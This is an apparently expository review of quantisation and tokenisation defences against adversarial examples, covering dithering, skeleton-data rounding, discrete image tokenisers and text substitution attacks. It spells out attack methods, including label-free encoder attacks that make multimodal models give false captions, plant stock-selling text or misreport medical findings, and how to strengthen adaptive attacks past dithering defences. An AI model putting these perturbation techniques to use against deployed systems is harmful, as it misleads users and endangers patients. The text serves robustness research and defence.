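Lo and Patel (2021), in *Error Diffusion Halftoning Against Adversarial Examples*, tried this on CIFAR-10 with two levels per colour channel. They ran five steps of PGD at 8/255, using the straight-through substitution for operations without a gradient. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in per cent.

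| Defence | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.03 / 0.01 | 83.31 / 51.15 |
| Blur | 90.17 / 0.20 | 75.96 / 44.59 |
| One-bit rounding | 78.87 / 15.26 | 71.66 / 47.34 |
| Error diffusion | 88.57 / 9.53 | 84.37 / 60.01 |

Without adversarial training, error diffusion gave less protection than plain rounding but kept far more accuracy on clean inputs. With adversarial training, it raised robust accuracy by almost nine points over the undefended network, while rounding lowered it.

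Part of that gain may come from a poor gradient estimate, since Lo and Patel acknowledge that error diffusion makes it hard for BPDA to approximate the gradient accurately. When one pixel crosses the threshold, its rounding error jumps, which can push the next pixel across as well, so a tiny change can rearrange many of the dots after it. The straight-through substitution leaves out these effects. Lo and Patel also used the same five-step attack to train the network, and networks with thermometer encoding had already learned to resist a weak attack but failed against a better one.

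### Dithering in front of a large model

Belousov and colleagues revived the idea in *Dithering Defense* for models too large to retrain. They used more than two levels and often blurred the dithered picture afterwards, which turns patterns of dots back into smooth shades. DINOv2 classified 27.52% of clean pictures correctly with two-level dithering alone, and 89.25% with a blur added.

The table gives classification accuracy at a budget of 3/255. SIA, the attack that averages gradients over randomly transformed copies, was the strongest of the three unaware attacks. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under an adaptive version of SIA.

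| Preprocessing | Clean | Unaware SIA | Adaptive SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | 0.39% | – |
| Three-level rounding | 85.85% | 65.66% | – |
| Blur alone | 90.83% | 69.72% | 67.37% |
| Three-level dithering | 91.74% | 75.23% | 69.33% |
| Three-level dithering and blur | 90.83% | 79.55% | 77.33% |
| Five-level dithering | 94.23% | 33.29% | 25.95% |

Error diffusion is better than plain rounding against an unaware attacker. Three-level dithering with a blur gave almost 14 points more accuracy than three-level rounding under SIA, and five points more on clean pictures. The results were better still with a larger DINOv2 model. In a search for matching photographs of buildings, that model with three-level dithering scored 88.58% on clean pictures and 88.85% on attacked ones, so the unaware attack did not lower its score.

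However, much of the protection comes from blur. Blur alone raised accuracy under SIA from 0.39% to 69.72%, and dithering added about ten points. In PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, 87.92% of yes-or-no answers were correct under SIA with blur alone, compared with 88.33% with three-level dithering.

### Is the adaptive attack strong enough?

The adaptive attack lowered accuracy by only about two points when the defence used dithering and blur. In this attack, Belousov and colleagues quantised the picture at either every step or a random half of the steps, and computed the gradient with the straight-through estimator. They tried both versions with 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 levels and reported the lowest accuracy of the ten combinations.

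If the attack worked properly, it should have been strongest when it used the same number of levels as the defence. But with the defence's three levels at every step, it was the weakest of the ten combinations, leaving accuracy at 89.91%, less than a percentage point below the clean figure. The strongest combination used 12 levels at half of the steps, so it was much closer to ignoring the defence. Attacks that quantised at every step also failed against a model with no defence. In one case, undefended accuracy was 91.61%, compared with 0.39% under the original attack.

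Belousov and colleagues explain that constant quantisation "over-constrains" the gradients. The perturbation worked on neither undithered nor dithered pictures, so the optimisation probably failed, rather than producing a perturbation that works only on dithered pictures. If so, the 77.33% mainly reflects how well an attack that barely accounts for dithering survives it, and gives little information about an attacker who handles dithering correctly.

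The test's handling of blur is a second weakness. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so an attacker can compute its gradient exactly. Belousov and colleagues describe no step that passes the gradient through the blur, and their results suggest that there was none. With blur as the only defence, accuracy under their adaptive attack was 67.37%. It was 0.20% in the tests by Lo and Patel, where the attacker had full access to the blurring step. Lo and Patel allowed larger perturbations and used smaller pictures and a different network, but those differences are unlikely to account for a gap of 67 percentage points.

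A stronger attack would apply BPDA to the whole defence, passing the gradient back exactly through the blur and unchanged through the dithering. Averaging the gradient over many slightly shifted or noisy copies of the image would smooth out the sudden rearrangements of dots.

An even simpler attack could leave out the dithering. Error diffusion preserves local averages, and blurring removes most other detail, so a picture that is dithered and then blurred should look much like one that is only blurred. An attacker could therefore use ordinary gradients to compute a perturbation for the model with only the blur, then try it on the full defence. If the two pictures are that similar, much of the perturbation should survive. No independent test of the defence appears to have been published, so its robustness against a competent adaptive attack remains unknown.

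### Rounding skeleton data

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *QCLR*, applied quantisation to skeleton data, the three-dimensional positions of 25 body joints over time. Their classifiers use this data to recognise human actions, such as waving or sitting down. A camera can extract the skeleton data locally and send it to a server without the video, but an attacker might alter it on the way.

QCLR quantises at two main points. It rounds every coordinate to the nearest 0.1, and inside the network it replaces some features with the nearest entries in learned codebooks, one with 512 entries for the arrangement of the joints and one with 256 for their movement. Chen, He and colleagues added it to three existing models and attacked them with the straight-through substitution. The table gives results for ActCLR, the most accurate of the three, on a dataset of 60 actions. Success rates count only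 recordings that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Version of ActCLR | Clean accuracy | PGD success, budget 0.01 | APGD success, budget 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.9% | 99.96% | 100% |
| Rounded input only | 76.27% | 72.71% | 41.27% |
| Quantised features only | 80.85% | 1.06% | 100% |
| Full QCLR | 77.47% | 1.30% | 41.40% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, and it was used here with a loss function intended to give more useful gradients. Against the full defence, APGD succeeded on 41.40% of recordings with a budget of 0.005, while PGD succeeded on 1.30% with a budget of 0.01. Any perturbation within the smaller budget is also within the larger one, so the true success rate at 0.01 must be at least 41.40%. PGD therefore missed almost all the successful perturbations available to it. The same pattern appears across all three models and datasets,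 with APGD succeeding between 31% and 67% of the time and PGD at most 13%.

Quantising the features seems to hide the gradient from PGD without making the model more robust. APGD still succeeded every time when feature quantisation was the only defence. APGD succeeds less often against the full version of QCLR only because that version also rounds the input, but Chen, He and colleagues take the lower success rate as evidence that QCLR does more than obscure gradients.

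Rounding the input seems to help at a budget of 0.005. Reducing the step from 0.1 to 0.05 raised APGD's success rate from 41.40% to 63.88%, and at a step of 0.01 it was 93.29%. A step of 0.1 is twenty times the budget, so if the coordinates were evenly spread, only about 10% would be close enough to a threshold to cross it. Such a coarse step would destroy too much detail in photographs, but here it lowered accuracy by only a few points. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, gave ActCLR almost no protection from APGD in the same test. At PGD's larger budget, however, the version with only rounded input failed on 72.71% of recordings, and the full defence may do no better against an attack that can get through the codebooks.

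Chen, He and colleagues also used BASAR, an attack that needs no gradients. It always causes a misclassification eventually, so they measured how far it had to move the joints. The average distance rose from 0.12 for the original ActCLR to 0.43 with QCLR, again because of the input rounding. But they did not adapt BASAR to the quantiser, and a similar advantage of four-bit rounding on ImageNet disappeared once Sitawarin and colleagues adapted their attack to it.

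## Do models with discrete input tokens resist small perturbations?

Models with discrete input tokens do not resist small perturbations unless trained to. Some multimodal models, which handle both pictures and text, first convert every picture into tokens, or entries from a fixed vocabulary. They do this with an image tokeniser, a quantiser that learns its levels during training. In published tests, changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 defeated most models built on ordinary tokenisers. Text is already discrete, so an attacker changes it by swapping one valid symbol for another.

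### How an image tokeniser works

A neural network called the encoder first turns the picture into T vectors, h₁ to h_T, each a list of d numbers. In older designs each vector describes one patch of the picture, while some newer designs spread the whole picture over a sequence of vectors. The tokeniser then compares each vector with every entry in a codebook, a learned table of K vectors e₁ to e_K, and outputs the number of the nearest one:

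qᵢ = the k for which ‖hᵢ − eₖ‖ is smallest

An image tokeniser represents a picture as a series of numbers called tokens. TiTok, for example, turns a colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels into 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. The tokens take up 1,664 bits, compared with about 1.6 million for the original picture. Discarding so much detail might also remove small perturbations.

The vectors that lie closer to one entry than to any other form that entry's cell. If a perturbation leaves every vector in its cell, the tokens stay the same, and so does the model's answer. Let d₁ be the distance from a vector to its nearest entry and d₂ the distance to the second nearest. The token is certain to stay the same if the vector moves by less than

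(d₂ − d₁) / 2

This resembles the guarantee for pixel thresholds, but the attacker's budget limits only pixel changes, and small changes in many pixels can make the encoder move the vector a long way.

Suppose the codebook has entries at (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the boundary between their cells is at 0.5 on the first coordinate. A vector at (0.45, 0) belongs to the first cell. Suppose its first coordinate is a weighted sum of the 768 values in a patch of 16 × 16 colour pixels, and every weight is +0.02 or −0.02. If an attacker changes each value by 1/255, the coordinate can rise by 768 × 0.02 / 255, or about 0.06. The vector then moves to (0.51, 0), which is in the second cell, so the token changes.

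A tokeniser rounds only after its encoder has added up the pixel values, when the perturbation has already accumulated, whereas a pixel quantiser rounds each value before the classifier adds them up. Noise accumulates in much the same way on a telephone line that has amplifiers along its length and a threshold only at the far end.

### Attacks on the tokeniser

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, published the first systematic study of such attacks. They did not try to change the token numbers directly, because the numbers are arbitrary labels and provide no gradient. Their attack instead moves the vectors as far as possible before quantisation, by looking for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises

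sum over i of ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖²

The attacker needs only the encoder, not the codebook, the correct label or the model that reads the tokens. One perturbation can therefore harm any model that uses the same tokeniser. For comparison, Bhagwatkar and colleagues also ran end-to-end attacks. These use the correct answer and follow the gradient through the whole model, with the straight-through substitution at the quantiser.

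They first built classifiers on three tokenisers, TiTok, UniTok and FlexTok, and tested them on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. In most cases, 100 steps of the label-free attack did nearly as much damage as the end-to-end attack, though it was less effective than the end-to-end attack at small budgets.

TiTok and UniTok are also parts of larger models. FuseLIP uses TiTok to classify pictures and to find the picture that matches a query combining an image and text. UniTok can classify pictures with a text encoder, and it supplies the visual input to a language model that answers questions and writes captions. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean pictures, then under end-to-end attacks at 2/255 and 4/255. The last column is for tokenisers that Bhagwatkar and colleagues adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 8/255.

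| Task | Model | Original tokeniser | Adversarially trained tokeniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, Imagenette | FuseLIP | 93.6 / 2.6 / 0.0 | 89.6 / 69.0 / 48.8 |
| Classification, ImageNet | UniTok | 67.3 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 58.3 / 40.3 / 23.6 |
| Retrieval, OI-Crop | FuseLIP | 71.8 / 7.4 / 0.8 | 62.0 / 48.8 / 35.8 |
| Retrieval, OI-Pos | FuseLIP | 69.2 / 5.4 / 1.4 | 64.8 / 51.2 / 35.6 |
| Questions, VQAv2 | UniTok with language model | 73.2 / 14.4 / 8.5 | 62.7 / 52.4 / 46.6 |

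The label-free attack was just as effective on ImageNet, reducing UniTok's accuracy to zero at 2/255. It was much weaker on the questions, leaving accuracy at 43.9%, perhaps because a model can guess some answers from the question's wording alone.

For captions, Bhagwatkar and colleagues show examples but give no success rate. They perturbed a picture by at most 4/255 to bring its vectors as close as possible to those of a second picture, and the language model then described the second picture. For instance, it captioned a still life of fruit as a resting Samoyed and a train as a panda. This attack did not need access to the language model. An attacker with access could also choose the exact words of the caption. In one example, a picture of a tennis player produced a caption telling the reader to sell their stocks.

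### Adversarial training without labels

Bhagwatkar and colleagues repaired the tokenisers by training the encoder to give an attacked picture the same vectors that the original encoder gave the clean one:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of the sum over i of ‖hᵢ^θ(x + δ) − hᵢ^original(x)‖² ]

Here θ stands for the new encoder's parameters. The training needs no labels, so any collection of images will do. Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained for one pass through ImageNet. They left the codebook and the rest of each model unchanged, so the new encoder could replace the old one. The quantiser makes this easier because the new vectors only need to fall in the same cells as the old ones, without matching them exactly.

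As the table shows, the training recovered much of the lost accuracy, including on tasks not used in the training. In the captioning examples, the language model still described the original pictures. Clean accuracy in the table fell by between four and eleven points, but it falls less when the perturbation budget in training is smaller. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained UniTok at 4/255, its clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.4 points, to 66.9%, and its accuracy under attack at 2/255 was 31.9%. Training at 16/255 gave almost the same robust accuracy, 32.1%, but clean accuracy fell to 42.3%.

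These figures come from end-to-end attacks. The label-free attack makes the models look much more robust. Against it, the UniTok trained at 4/255 kept 66.3% at a budget of 2/255, more than twice the 31.9% it kept against the end-to-end attacks. Counts of the tokens changed by the label-free attack also overstate robustness. After TiTok had the same training, the label-free attack at 2/255 changed, on average, none of its 128 tokens. Yet end-to-end attacks with that budget lowered FuseLIP's accuracy on Imagenette from 91.8% to 63.6%, so they must have changed tokens.

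Training a whole classifier with labels works better on the task it was trained for, but does not carry over to other tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained a TiTok classifier this way on Imagenette, and it kept 79.4% accuracy at 2/255. When they put its tokeniser back into FuseLIP, clean accuracy on the two retrieval tasks fell to 31.8% and 15.2%, compared with about 60% on both after label-free training. Label-free training was also more than twice as fast per image, because it updates only the encoder.

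Both the attack and the remedy adapt earlier work on continuous encoders, which pass their vectors on without rounding them to a codebook. *Robust CLIP* (2024) applied the same kind of training to CLIP, a widely used continuous encoder. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not compare the two types directly, but the published figures follow the same pattern. An attack at 2/255 reduced CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to zero. After label-free training at 4/255, CLIP had 70.4% clean accuracy and 52.4% under attack, both higher than UniTok's figures after training at the same budget. The models and their training differ in too many ways to show that discrete tokens reduce robustness, but these results provide no evidence that they improve it.

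### Changed tokens and changed answers

An attack can change nearly all of a model's input tokens without changing its answer. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran the label-free attack on FuseLIP at 4/255, even the failed attempts changed about 125 of the 128 tokens.

Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, tested this on X-rays, retinal photographs and pictures of skin lesions. They attacked MedITok, a tokeniser that has UniTok's design but was trained on medical data, inside LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images. Both versions of their attack push each vector towards the nearest cell boundary. In one version, moving a vector further after its token has changed does not improve the attack's objective, while the other version keeps pushing the vector.

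With changes of up to 4/255 of the brightness range, both versions of the attack changed nearly every token. The version that stopped at the boundary left 98% of the answers intact. The version that kept pushing moved the vectors about twice as far and left 1% intact, making the model report disease in a healthy retina and describe a malignant lesion as benign. Random noise of the same size changed 75% of the tokens and did no harm. The test used only 20 images from each of three datasets, but the difference between 98% and 1% is too large to be due to chance.

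A tokeniser therefore fails at the basic job of a digital receiver, which is to output the same symbol despite a little random noise. *Tokenize Image as a Set* (2025) also found that random noise changes the tokens of several tokenisers, and that stronger noise changes more of them. The model still works despite these changes, probably because neighbouring codebook entries represent similar things, so a vector that only just crosses a boundary is assigned an entry with a similar meaning. With thousands of entries packed closely together, the quantised vectors follow the encoder's output almost as a continuous signal would, so when an attacker moves that output a long way, the change reaches the model.

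The damage also depends on whether a system classifies the tokens directly or first decodes them back into a picture. Loughzali and colleagues scored classifiers by the chance that they rank a diseased case above a healthy one, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. An attack that used the correct labels, with changes of about 1/255, reduced the score for decoded pictures to almost zero with all four tokenisers they tested. Classifiers that used the tokens directly stayed between 0.74 and 0.78. With MedITok, the label-free attack did more damage to direct classification, leaving a score of 0.24, compared with 0.92 for decoded pictures.

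One of the four tokenisers, FSQ, has no learned codebook. It rounds each number in a vector to fixed levels, which is similar to bit-depth reduction applied after the encoder instead of before it. FSQ resisted the label-free attack better than MedITok did, but the attack with labels reduced it to zero on decoded pictures, as it did the other three.

Loughzali and colleagues tried six defences, and none protected both uses of the tokens. Their version of encoder training resisted the attack used in training but failed under BPDA. But they trained on only 128 images per dataset, whereas Bhagwatkar and colleagues used more than a million, so this failure is weak evidence against encoder training at the larger scale.

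### Symbol substitution in text

Text has no small perturbations for a quantiser to erase. A pixel value can change from 0.34 to 0.35, but no letter lies between "a" and "b". An attacker has to replace, insert or delete whole symbols, and the attack budget is the number of such edits.

In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used CLIP's text encoder to sort news items into four topics. An attack that changed a single character in each text reduced accuracy from 74.4% to 44.7%, and changing four characters reduced it to close to zero.

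Language models also group characters into tokens, so a minor typo can change the whole token sequence, as *See the Text* (2025) points out. A tokeniser that stores "football" as one token might split "foptball" into three unrelated ones. In the paper's tests, a model that read questions as pictures of text lost less accuracy to misspellings than one that read ordinary tokens.

Discrete input does give a defender one advantage, because the possible edits are countable. If a news item has 200 characters and each could be any of 96 symbols, there are 200 × 95, or 19,000, ways to replace one character. A defender could run the classifier on all of them to certify the item against single-character replacements, as Chen and colleagues did for handwritten digits with few grey pixels. But there are about 5 quadrillion ways to replace four characters, so the method soon becomes impractical.

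Adversarial training helps here too. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the text encoder to give an edited sentence nearly the same vector as the original, again without labels. Accuracy under the one-character attack rose from 44.7% to 60.1%, and clean accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

A spelling checker can undo some edits because most random strings of letters are not words, but it cannot undo an edit that turns one word into another. For example, "The film is not good" and "The film is now good" differ by one letter, and both are correct English. In coding theory terms, English has a minimum distance of one, so a reader who sees only the altered sentence cannot tell that it was changed.

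That example also changes the meaning, so a classifier ought to change its answer. The same problem makes attacks that replace whole words hard to interpret. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model, on film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% by replacing 6.1% of the words, or about 13 in a review of average length, with supposed synonyms. But *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) used human judges to examine four attacks of this kind and estimated that 96% to 99% of the altered texts no longer meant the same thing. One-character typos are better evidence of a real weakness, since people can usually still read the original word.

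Certificates against word swaps also exist. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) trains small text classifiers so that the gradient and its rate of change stay within known limits, which limits how far any allowed swap can move the output. The allowed swaps are between words that lie close together in the model's own vector space, so the certificate does not cover an attacker who uses any other word.

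### Restoring a symbol and trusting its sender

Thresholding recovers the symbol put on the wire but does not identify who put it there. An attacker who can only add a disturbance smaller than the noise margin cannot change the symbol the receiver reads. But if the attacker can disconnect a sender that is transmitting a 0 and apply a valid high voltage instead, the receiver correctly reads a 1. A repeater further along would then regenerate the forged signal just as it would a genuine one.

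Error-correcting codes have the same limitation. The three-bit code withstands an attacker who can change only one bit, but an attacker who can change all three can replace 000 with 111. Because 111 is a valid codeword, the receiver finds no error to correct. The code works only if the attacker can't change too many of the bits, and the code itself can't ensure that.

More redundancy doesn't help if the attacker can recalculate it. Suppose a bank sends the amount 471 followed by the sum of its digits, 12. If noise turns 471 into 971, the digits add to 17, and the receiver notices the mismatch. But an attacker who knows the rule can send 971 followed by 17, and the check passes. The more elaborate checksums in computer networks catch many more accidental errors, but anyone who knows the formula can recalculate them too.

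A message authentication code prevents this by computing a check value from the message and a secret key that the sender and receiver share. An attacker without the key can change the message but cannot produce the matching value, so the receiver rejects the forgery. The code detects changes but, unlike an error-correcting code, does not repair them. A single bit flipped by noise also leads to rejection, so a receiver on a noisy line corrects errors before checking the authentication code.

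A valid code shows that someone with the key produced the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the content is harmless. If a camera attached such a code to every photograph it took, the code would expose any perturbation that an attacker later added to the file. But the camera would also attach a valid code to a photograph of a printed adversarial picture, like those that Kurakin and colleagues photographed with a phone.
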